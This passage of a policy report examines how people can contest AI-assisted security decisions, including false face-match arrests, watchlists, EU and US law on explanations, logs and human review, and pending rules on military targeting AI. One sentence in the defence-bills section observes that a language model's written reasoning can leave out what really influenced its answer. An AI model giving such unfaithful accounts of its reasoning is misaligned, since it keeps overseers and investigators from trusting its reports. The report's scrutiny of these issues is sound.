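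Delaying a strike on a fixed site may do little harm. If a day's delay would lead to one death on average and a mistaken strike would kill 150 people, a commander would need to be more than 99.3% sure of the target to justify striking immediately. The duty to verify a target applies regardless of this calculation.

### Attacks that move faster than approval

Many defenders would object that an attacker won't wait for two people to approve a response. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first computer they broke into, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. CrowdStrike benefits from this message because it sells defences against such attacks, but nobody can review an alert properly in 27 seconds. Even the median of 28.7 minutes in Canale's simulation would often be too slow, though the two measurements may not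 start at the same moment.

The objection is therefore right about the first steps to contain an attack. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions software may take immediately and within what limits. These actions must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. All others wait for approval or stay unavailable to the software. This preserves speed, but the person who sets the rule cannot foresee every situation, such as the migration in SecODD's first scenario.

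The objection about speed is much weaker for irreversible steps. Once the software has disconnected an infected computer, the attacker can no longer use it to spread, and staff can take a day to decide whether to wipe it. Speed is also a poor reason to skip checks on a building that has been in a target database for years.

Fast automatic responses can also help an attacker. If software locks accounts after failed logins, someone can lock out a whole company by typing wrong passwords. Ghanem therefore wants agencies to consider, before automating an action, whether an adversary can influence the information it relies on. Limiting how many accounts the software can lock would also reduce the damage.

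The objection is strongest when there is no time to wait and no reversible alternative, as when a missile is seconds away from a ship. Ghanem's framework covers software security and leaves physical systems to be treated separately, because their actions often cannot be undone. A navy could still set limits in advance on where its defences may fire automatically and at what kinds of object, and switch off automatic fire when civilian aircraft are nearby. Neither a rollback nor a second signature will help if the system misidentifies an aircraft within those limits.

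## How can an affected person challenge a decision?

If the traveller in the border case wants more than a letter saying the agency has removed the flag, she has to know that the agency made a decision about her, find out that software contributed to it, get the reasons, get the evidence, find a body that can overrule the agency, and obtain a ruling while it can still help her. Contestability is the practical ability to do all this and have the decision changed. If 80% of the people who reached each of these six stages got through it, about 26% would get through all of them (0.8⁶).

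The traveller at least knew about the refusal, because the airline's screen showed it. Someone who is searched at every airport may suspect a watchlist is the reason but have no way to confirm it.

### Arrests after a false face match

People know at once when police arrest them, but they may not learn what led to the arrest. Facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns the most similar faces, some of which will belong to innocent people if the database is large. If the software wrongly matched one face in a million, a search of 10 million photos would produce an average of ten false matches, whether or not the culprit was in the database.

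ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* counts at least 14 publicly known cases in which US police wrongfully arrested someone because of a false facial recognition match. The earliest arrest was in New Jersey in February 2019, and three were in Detroit. The true number is probably higher, because a defendant who never hears about the search cannot object to it.

Judges may not be told about the use of facial recognition either. In a Cleveland murder case, police asked for a warrant to search the home of a man named Tolbert without telling the judge that they had relied on it, according to ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief*. The trial judge later excluded the evidence they found. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025, but it did not rule that police may hide a match. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* explains that the trial judge had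 not addressed whether the police made false statements deliberately or recklessly, or whether the rest of their application justified a search. A defendant may therefore have to prove that an officer misled the judge deliberately or recklessly, which is much harder than proving that the application never mentioned the software.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives an example of what an application can leave out. Police suspected the ACLU's client, a man named Dillon, over an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. He lived in Fort Myers, at the other end of the state. The complaint alleges that the officer did not tell the judge that the suspect's picture was of poor quality, that Dillon's physical features were different, or that a search of licence-plate records indicated his vehicles had not been in the area. These are one side's allegations, but a judge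 would need such facts to assess a match.

Police can also add evidence that seems independent but isn't. After software matched Robert Williams to a shoplifter in Detroit, the police showed his photo and five others to a security contractor who had seen the shoplifter only on video. She picked Williams. The software had already selected him because he resembled the man in the video, so her choice added very little to the evidence against him.

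In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud after a false face recognition match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that, at this stage, the detective did not have qualified immunity, a defence that often protects US officials from such lawsuits. The ruling is preliminary and concerns a match that allegedly had no other evidence behind it, so it would be less help to someone like Williams, whose match came with a weak identification by a witness.

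Internal rules did not prevent these arrests. Osorio says in his complaint that his local police department already treated matches only as leads. According to a complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the arresting officer in a Reno, Nevada, case testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on facial recognition required corroboration and that there had been none. In *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, McConvey (2026) reports similar allegations against police in North Dakota from a woman who spent six months in jail.

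A court can object to a search itself even if the software makes no mistake, for example when cameras read every number plate correctly. In October, Koebler (2026) reported in *Watch Footage of the Flock Search a Judge Ruled Unconstitutional* on a police search of Flock, a company whose cameras record passing cars' number plates.

### The right to reasons in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A security agency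 would normally rely on a law, which must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't specify them.

The word "solely" in Article 22 is the traveller's biggest obstacle, because an officer confirmed her refusal and the agency would argue that the article does not apply. Her best reply comes from the SCHUFA case of 2023, in which a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score from a credit agency. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the bank could argue that it had not calculated the score, and the credit agency could argue that it had not refused the loan. The ruling does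 not fit the traveller's case exactly, because the border agency both runs the software and makes the decision. But it would be odd if a score that an officer approves in a minute counted for less than one that a bank relies on.

If Article 22 applies, the person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what this means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The firm that produced the score told her only that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was good.

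The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of how such a decision is made and of its result, even when the system is complex. The explanation has to let the person see which of their data the system used and how. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. For a score like CK's, it may be enough to say how much the result would have changed with different data.

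The border agency therefore could not just tell the traveller that a return ticket would have let her board, even though this is true. It would also have to explain, in a way she could understand, which data it used, including the resemblance between her name and a suspect's. A separate right of access to her data would let her check whether the data were correct.

An explanation can also be false. To check the firm's explanation, an expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that it disclose the formula, CK's value on each factor, and the scores it had given other people in the six months before and after hers. If people with similar data had much better scores, the explanation was missing something. The firm objected, citing trade secrets. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the solution as closed proceedings, in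 which the firm gives the disputed material to a court or regulator that decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

These rights are weaker against the police. When an authority processes data to prevent or investigate crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive bans solely automated decisions that harm or significantly affect people, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, at least a right to human intervention. The directive's right of access doesn't explicitly cover the logic behind a decision, and governments can restrict access to protect an investigation or public security. The person can then ask a data protection authority to check the records, but that authority need only confirm that it has done so.

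Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an officer made with the help of a high-risk AI system, not only those made solely by AI. It lets people ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But it does not give them a right to have the decision changed, and other laws can restrict the right to an explanation. *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (datenrecht.ch, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, so agencies may not yet keep the records that an explanation would need.

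That postponement was part of a package of reforms called the Digital Omnibus, another part of which would rewrite Article 22. Two opponents of the change have raised similar objections. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, warns that the European Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) also objects. Article 22 already has broad exceptions, so the effect of the rewrite would depend heavily on which safeguards survived. European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes the proposal as still with two committees in the spring of 2026, and in June Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described the two parts as having "diverged sharply". The part that became law this summer amends the AI Act and does not change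 Article 22.

### When most automatic matches are wrong

Airlines must send EU governments booking data on passengers flying into or out of the EU. Special units compare these passenger name records with watchlists and with criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the system, and the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) upheld it with strict conditions. One reason for the conditions was the number of false matches. The court said that when staff reviewed the people the software had identified in 2018 and 2019, at least five in six were false matches.

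The European Commission (2020) gives the percentages for 2018, and the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, gives those for 2019. For every million passengers, they work out as follows:

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Staff confirmed or passed on | 400 | 1,100 |
| Staff rejected | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Share of flags rejected | 84% | 81% |

The figures for 2019 fall slightly short of the court's "at least" five in six (83%), but the difference is too small to matter to its argument. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) also cautions that countries did not use a standard counting method.

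As in the earlier example of a million travellers, most flags can be wrong even if the system is right about almost everyone. Suppose that in 2019 all 1,100 people whom staff passed on deserved attention and that the software missed nobody. It would then have wrongly flagged 4,800 of the other 998,900 passengers and correctly not flagged the remaining 99.5%.

In general, if *b* is the share of passengers who belong to the group the system is looking for, *s* the share of them it flags, and *f* the share of everyone else it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

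*b* × *s* ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With *b* at 0.11%, *s* at 100% and *f* at 0.48%, this is about 19%. If the system were looking only for terrorists, and one passenger in 100,000 was a terrorist, only about one flag in 480 would be correct at the same error rate. The 1,100 were people staff considered worth a closer look, and most were presumably not terrorists.

At these rates, a flag is poor grounds for refusing anyone without further checks. The CJEU therefore required staff to review every match using clear and objective criteria, and to keep records of the review. Authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's where the two differ. The criteria must also take account of facts in a passenger's favour. The traveller's reason for buying a one-way ticket would count, but the agency has no way to record it. The European Commission suggested that airlines might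 have to collect passengers' dates of birth, which would let the software rule out many people who share a suspect's name.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight they give them, without human review. It worried that nobody might be able to say why an opaque program had produced a match, which would undermine human review and deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court. The same concern would apply to a model that a company trains once and then freezes, but the ban's wording does not seem to cover such a model, so the ban's scope is uncertain.

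While the authority is handling the case, it must let passengers learn enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue, but it can keep the criteria themselves secret. If they sue, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passengers must be able to examine this material too, except where State security is under threat, an exception that could cover many of the cases in which the evidence matters most.

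### Due process and secret formulas in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away someone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court decided that officials did not have to hold a hearing before they stopped a man's disability benefits. It set out three things for courts to weigh: the person's interest; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

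Suppose 10 of every 100 people on a watchlist are there by mistake, and that telling all 100 why they are listed would allow six of those mistakes to be corrected. It would also warn the 90 people whom the government has good reason to watch. Courts have to make roughly this comparison, although they do not calculate it and the government rarely publishes the numbers.

Secret formulas make the risk of a mistake hard to estimate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man sentenced to six years in prison objected that the judge had seen his COMPAS score, and that the developer's trade secrets kept him from checking how it was calculated. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it required reports containing such scores to warn judges about the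 scores' limits, and it barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

One weakness in the reasoning is that Loomis could correct a wrong answer about his criminal record but had no way to discover whether the formula gave a correct answer too much weight. Warning the judge that scores may be unreliable does not help much, because the judge still doesn't know whether this one is too high.

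Teachers in Houston did better a year later. Their school district used a private company's formula to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company kept the formula secret even from the district. Correcting one teacher's score could also change everyone else's, so the district was reluctant to correct any. A federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, and he let their due process claim go to trial. The two sides then settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

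The judge did not order the company to reveal its formula. He wrote that if a public body's use of a secret algorithm violates due process, the right remedy is to stop the use and let the formula stay secret. This is a useful answer to the claim that accountability requires companies to give up their trade secrets. By this reasoning, a border agency could keep its supplier's model secret but could not refuse people based on the score alone. The case has limits as a precedent. It ended in a settlement, and a low score directly threatened the teachers' jobs, whereas the judge in Loomis had given separate reasons for the sentence.

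Probably none of this would help the hypothetical traveller at the American border. The Supreme Court held in 1950 that a foreigner seeking to enter for the first time has only the procedural rights that Congress grants. The main American cases on watchlists are about citizens and permanent residents.

### The No Fly List and state secrets

The US government's No Fly List names people who are not allowed to board flights to, from or over the country. For years, people who complained received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on it. Thirteen citizens and permanent residents sued, and in *Latif v. Holder* (2014) a federal judge in Oregon applied the *Mathews* test and ruled for them. She found that being unable to fly was a serious loss, and that the risk of a mistake was high because they could not correct evidence they had never seen. She ordered the government to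 create a new procedure.

The government now tells US citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the list, and sometimes gives them an unclassified summary of the reasons. In 2019 an appeals court ruled that this was enough for the plaintiffs who were still on the list, although the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence. Because of the lawsuit, people can now complete the first stage of a challenge and part of the third, but they still do not get the evidence.

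The government can also try to end a challenge by giving the person what they asked for. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents had offered to take him off the No Fly List if he became an informant. He sued in 2013, and in 2016 the government removed his name without explanation and argued that there was nothing left to decide. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had promised only not to relist him based on the information it currently had. That promise did not rule out listing him again if he did the same things in future. The border agency's letter to the traveller has the same weakness, because it removes her flag without assuring her that the next model will not flag her for the same reason.

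A stronger obstacle is the state secrets privilege, which lets the US government withhold evidence whose disclosure could endanger national security. The head of the responsible department must formally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger of that harm. If the judge upholds the privilege, neither side can use the evidence. The judge may have to dismiss the whole case if, without that evidence, the person cannot prove it or the government cannot defend itself.

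The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), shows the risk of trusting the government's secrecy claims. The widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash sought the accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal without reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little that looked like a military secret. An appeals court still refused to reopen the case in 2005.

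Secrecy can also hide simple mistakes, even when no AI is involved. In 2004 an FBI agent ticked a few wrong boxes on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the No Fly List. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport the following January. She sued, but the government repeatedly claimed that the evidence was secret. It took her more than nine years to clear her name, because a judge established what had happened only in 2014.

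### Challenging a whole system in the United Kingdom

Unlike most of these people, Ed Bridges was able to challenge a system before it harmed him. South Wales Police had scanned the faces of crowds in Cardiff and compared them with a watchlist, and Bridges believed the cameras had scanned him twice. The software never matched him to anyone, and the police deleted the images of people it did not match. He sued anyway, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had acted unlawfully.

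The court found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The police had also never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer would not disclose its training data. The court considered that understandable but held that the police still had a duty to check for themselves. An agency in this position has to test the software another way or not use it.

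This kind of challenge avoids several stages at which individual complaints fail. Bridges didn't need to know why the software had reached a particular result, because he was challenging the rules under which the police used it. But he could succeed only because the police used their cameras openly. Nobody can bring such a case against a targeting or screening system whose existence is secret. A ruling that a system is unlawful also doesn't establish whether the system was wrong about any particular person.

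The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced most of the UK's version of the Article 22 ban on automated decisions with a general permission, though it kept tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply when there was no "meaningful human involvement". This is a better test than whether an officer clicked a button, because a minute spent looking at a score might well not count as meaningful. But the police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security or protecting an investigation, and the affected person may then never learn about the decision, although someone must reconsider it as soon as reasonably practicable.

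### Can someone else examine the secret evidence?

The UK has a procedure for cases where the government says it cannot show the person concerned its evidence. The judge sees the evidence in a closed hearing, along with a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the person's interests. The advocate can question the government's witnesses, point out weaknesses in its case and argue that it should disclose more. But after seeing the secret evidence, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the person without permission.

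Unlike the American privilege, this procedure keeps the evidence in the case. A person whose lawsuit would otherwise collapse can win on the basis of documents they will never see, though the government can also win with the same documents. Critics object that a trial in which one side cannot hear the case against it is unfair, however good the advocate is. The procedure is easier to defend when the alternative is no trial than when the government could disclose the evidence with some harm.

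European courts have required that people challenging security decisions receive a minimum of information about the case against them. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, needed enough information to give their advocates useful instructions. In 2013 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of ZZ, a man with French and Algerian nationality whom the UK had refused to let return in 2005. It held that he had to be told at least the essence of the grounds against him, even if the government could keep the evidence for them secret.

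How much an advocate can achieve depends on the kind of mistake:

| Possible mistake | Could the advocate find it alone? |
|---|---|
| The suspect has a different date of birth | Yes, by comparing the file with her passport |
| The model gives name matches too much weight | Perhaps, with a technical expert and access to the model |
| An informant lied about where she was last May | Probably not, unless someone can ask her |
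| She bought a one-way ticket because her father was dying | No, unless she has already mentioned it |

Few special advocates could test a model themselves, because they are lawyers. They would need experts with security clearances, who are scarce, and the same kinds of access as other auditors. For example, an expert could rerun the model without the name match and tell the judge whether the recommendation changed. A closed hearing suits this kind of testing because the supplier's secrets and the agency's criteria could stay confidential.

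The person could help correct the last two mistakes in the table if the agency disclosed a little more. Telling a traveller "we believe you met a suspect in Istanbul in May" might reveal an informant, but "your name resembles one on our list" reveals almost nothing and would let most wrongly matched travellers clear themselves at once. An agency that withholds both because the file is classified is withholding far more than it needs to protect its sources.

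### Getting a remedy in time

CK won her first court ruling in October 2019, and it became final. The company still sent her nothing further, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and the CJEU did not explain what she was owed until February 2025. By then the litigation had lasted more than five years, although it concerned a phone contract and involved no military secrets. Fikre was still litigating whether his case could go ahead 11 years after he filed it.

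Long cases can still change procedures for other people, as *Latif* did. They also matter to someone who remains on a list. But the traveller's father died two days after the refusal, so only a remedy within hours would have helped her. Courts in many countries can make emergency orders, but a judge who knows only that a secret system produced a score of 87 is unlikely to overrule a border agency that evening.

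The agency itself could act faster. It could keep an officer on call who did not make the original decision, can see what raised the score, and has the authority to clear the flag. At check-in, the traveller would need to receive a phone number and a short reason for the flag, such as a possible name match. Comparing two dates of birth takes a few minutes. If the agency received 200 such calls a day and each took 15 minutes, it would need 50 hours of staff time a day, or about seven people working seven-hour shifts.

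The United States already has a partial version. Travellers whom the authorities repeatedly confuse with someone else can apply for a redress number and enter it when they book, which helps the screening software tell the two people apart. But they have to apply in advance, and most learn they need the number only after an airline or border officer has stopped them.

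## Which rules require logs, explanations and human review, and whom do they exempt?

If the law had required the border agency to keep the data behind the traveller's score, she could have challenged that data. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring this. It sets rules on logs and human oversight for AI systems that police and border agencies use. These rules do not apply yet, and they exempt armed forces and intelligence services.

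### What the AI Act requires

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes software that assesses the security risk of people who want to enter an EU country, so it would cover the tool that gave the traveller an 87. A provider can sometimes argue that a listed system is too harmless to count as high-risk, but not if the system profiles people, as a risk-scoring tool does.

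Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people notice risks and monitor how the system works, but the article specifies their contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. An agency with a scoring tool might therefore comply by logging the time, the model version and the score, without keeping the data used to produce the score. European standards bodies are drafting technical standards that could make the duty more precise.

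Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Six months would have been enough for the traveller's complaint, which took six weeks, but not for a lawsuit like CK's over her phone contract, which lasted more than five years. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. The documentation describes the system but need not include a working copy, so an investigator could have a full description of the old model but be unable to run it.

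Article 14 requires providers to build systems that people can oversee. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. ZEW had recommended testing how many mistakes overseers catch, but Article 14 does not require anyone to do so. Deployers must be able to interpret the system's output, and Article 86 gives affected people a limited right to an explanation.

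The strictest rule on review concerns remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if the requirement is considered disproportionate. These are the fields in which a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

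When police search recorded images for a face, they still may not take a decision that harms someone based solely on the result. They also need approval from a judge or a similar authority within 48 hours, unless the search is to first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The search that led Detroit's police to Robert Williams was roughly this kind of first identification, so it might not have needed approval in the EU.

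### Secrecy, enforcement and dates

Providers of high-risk systems, and public authorities that use them, must register in an EU database. Most of the database is public, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. An inspector could therefore look up whether the traveller's score came from a registered system, but the traveller could not. In most of the American cases, no outsider can check this.

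The inspector would usually be a data protection authority, which can demand logs and documents. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Each country decides whether its own public authorities can be fined, so a border agency could escape a penalty that its supplier would have to pay.

None of these duties for police and border systems applies yet. The EU originally set them to begin on 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before that deadline. It took effect three days later. The dates are now:

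| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems listed in Annex III, including those for police and borders |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older systems that public authorities already use, according to the Act's 2024 text |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers AI used in law enforcement. The 2030 date may matter more than the delay, because an agency that installs its scoring software before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design could run it until then without the logs the Act requires. But the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibited practices, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes.

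### Who falls outside the Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it can apply whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Purely military use of the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025 would be outside the Act. If an army lent the same software to the police to look for suspects, the Act would cover that use.

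Because of the word "exclusively" in Article 2, a company cannot exempt a product it sells to police by also selling it to an intelligence service. The word offers less protection when a government decides that a border watchlist is a matter of national security. The Court of Justice has held in surveillance cases that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but nobody has yet tested how far that principle limits Article 2.

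Network defenders are mostly exempt from the high-risk duties for a different reason. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, but the Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count. Security software that could wipe a server by mistake would therefore probably not have to keep the logs that Article 12 requires.

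The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a broader treaty on AI. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among those that signed it when it opened in September 2024, but it binds only those that ratify it. Parties must ensure that records exist of AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that affected people get enough information to contest decisions. The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. A country that ratifies the treaty can therefore exclude most of the decisions in which armed forces and intelligence services use AI.

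### American rules in force

The main American policy on AI in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the relevant personnel can audit and explain the technology. Senior officials must review most weapons that are fully autonomous before development and again before use, though the deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase about human judgment has never had a clear definition.

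The directive governs weapon systems, such as a missile that flies to a target an officer has chosen, but not software like Maven that puts the target on the officer's list. It also excludes cyber tools, such as an automated system that wipes an enemy's computers.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. The Pentagon must now review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed schedule for revision.

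Trump also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on national security AI "and associated guidance", removing a framework that had come with the memorandum. The framework banned some uses and required agencies to test high-impact systems, assess their risks, list them every year and have trained people oversee them. It let officials grant waivers and gave affected people no right to sue, but inspectors could compare an agency's conduct with the framework's requirements.

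NSPM-11 holds commanders and heads of agencies accountable, and it requires systems to be reliable and controllable. It does not mention logs or explanations for affected people. Its promises on civil liberties concern American citizens, so they would not help families in Minab. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Trump left the details to a policy that officials had to write within the same 90 days, along with a classified annex.

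That policy is supposed to follow the rules for ordinary agencies "to the extent appropriate". Those rules are in two memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The first, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and offer affected people an appeal where appropriate. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Under the second, M-25-22, agencies are to write contracts that let them monitor the AI they buy.

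These protections would help the traveller if she were refused entry to the United States, but neither memorandum covers national security systems, which include computer systems used for intelligence work, military command and weapons. The protection people get from M-25-21 therefore depends on how often officials decide that following it would not be "appropriate".

Rules also need staff to apply them. The Government Accountability Office looked at the Pentagon office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022. By February 2026, the Pentagon office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

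Suppliers have little power to impose safeguards that the rules don't require. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected safeguards Anthropic had proposed for its contract, then designated the company a supply chain risk when it objected. NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. This protects soldiers from losing software they need in the middle of a battle, but it also prevents a company from withdrawing a model on its own after discovering that it produces false targets.

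### The defence bills

Congress sets defence policy every year in the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress had not passed the final 2027 version by early December 2026, so the provisions on military AI were still proposals.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise, intervene in and stop a system, and that the system keep records of "target selection data and logic". The Pentagon would also need a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would test whether systems work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

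Investigators need a record of the data behind a target, but "logic" could mean almost anything. For a language model, the Pentagon might store the model's written reasoning, which can leave out what really influenced the answer. The repository has a similar weakness, because the strike might not count as a system failure if Maven processed the false entry for the Minab school exactly as its designers intended. According to Just Security, most of the senators' proposals focus on technical failures, and few require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on a system.

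The House version would address the gap in Directive 3000.09 more directly by extending the policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, which would include Maven. The Pentagon would have to add requirements on auditability, traceability and human intervention, but it would write them itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, as saying the Pentagon had used many such systems to plan strikes in Iran and would now need some governance for them.

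Individual senators have gone further. Adam Schiff would make a named commander legally accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and would require tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence. Elissa Slotkin would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but let the defense secretary waive the ban if a system made no more errors than trained people. The waiver's standard can be hard to meet. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. The Senate's draft adopts Slotkin's ban without the waiver.

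### Rules for the companies that build the models

AI developers have made separate commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

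The accord is voluntary. It also concerns only providers, whereas the records of a particular strike or refusal are mostly with the deployer.

Congress is also considering binding rules for developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

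- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Government evaluators with permanent access could learn much more than an auditor who depends on a contract. They might find, for example, that a model often confuses people with similar names. But someone would still have to warn the border agency, and the agency would have to act.

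### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the National Security Council, uses the term "double black box" for secret agencies that use opaque models. Secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing what an agency does, and the agency's own staff can't see how the model reached a result because it is too complex. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her 2025 book on the subject, she explains how this weakens the people who are supposed to check agencies on the public's behalf.

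An agency's own lawyers can ask an official why he chose a target, but they cannot easily find out which factors a model weighs or whether a contractor trained it on illegally collected data. Engineers make some of the choices that lawyers and policymakers used to make, because they decide which outcomes a system should prioritise. Lawyers have struggled with much simpler technology. Deeks recalls that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that oversees such surveillance.

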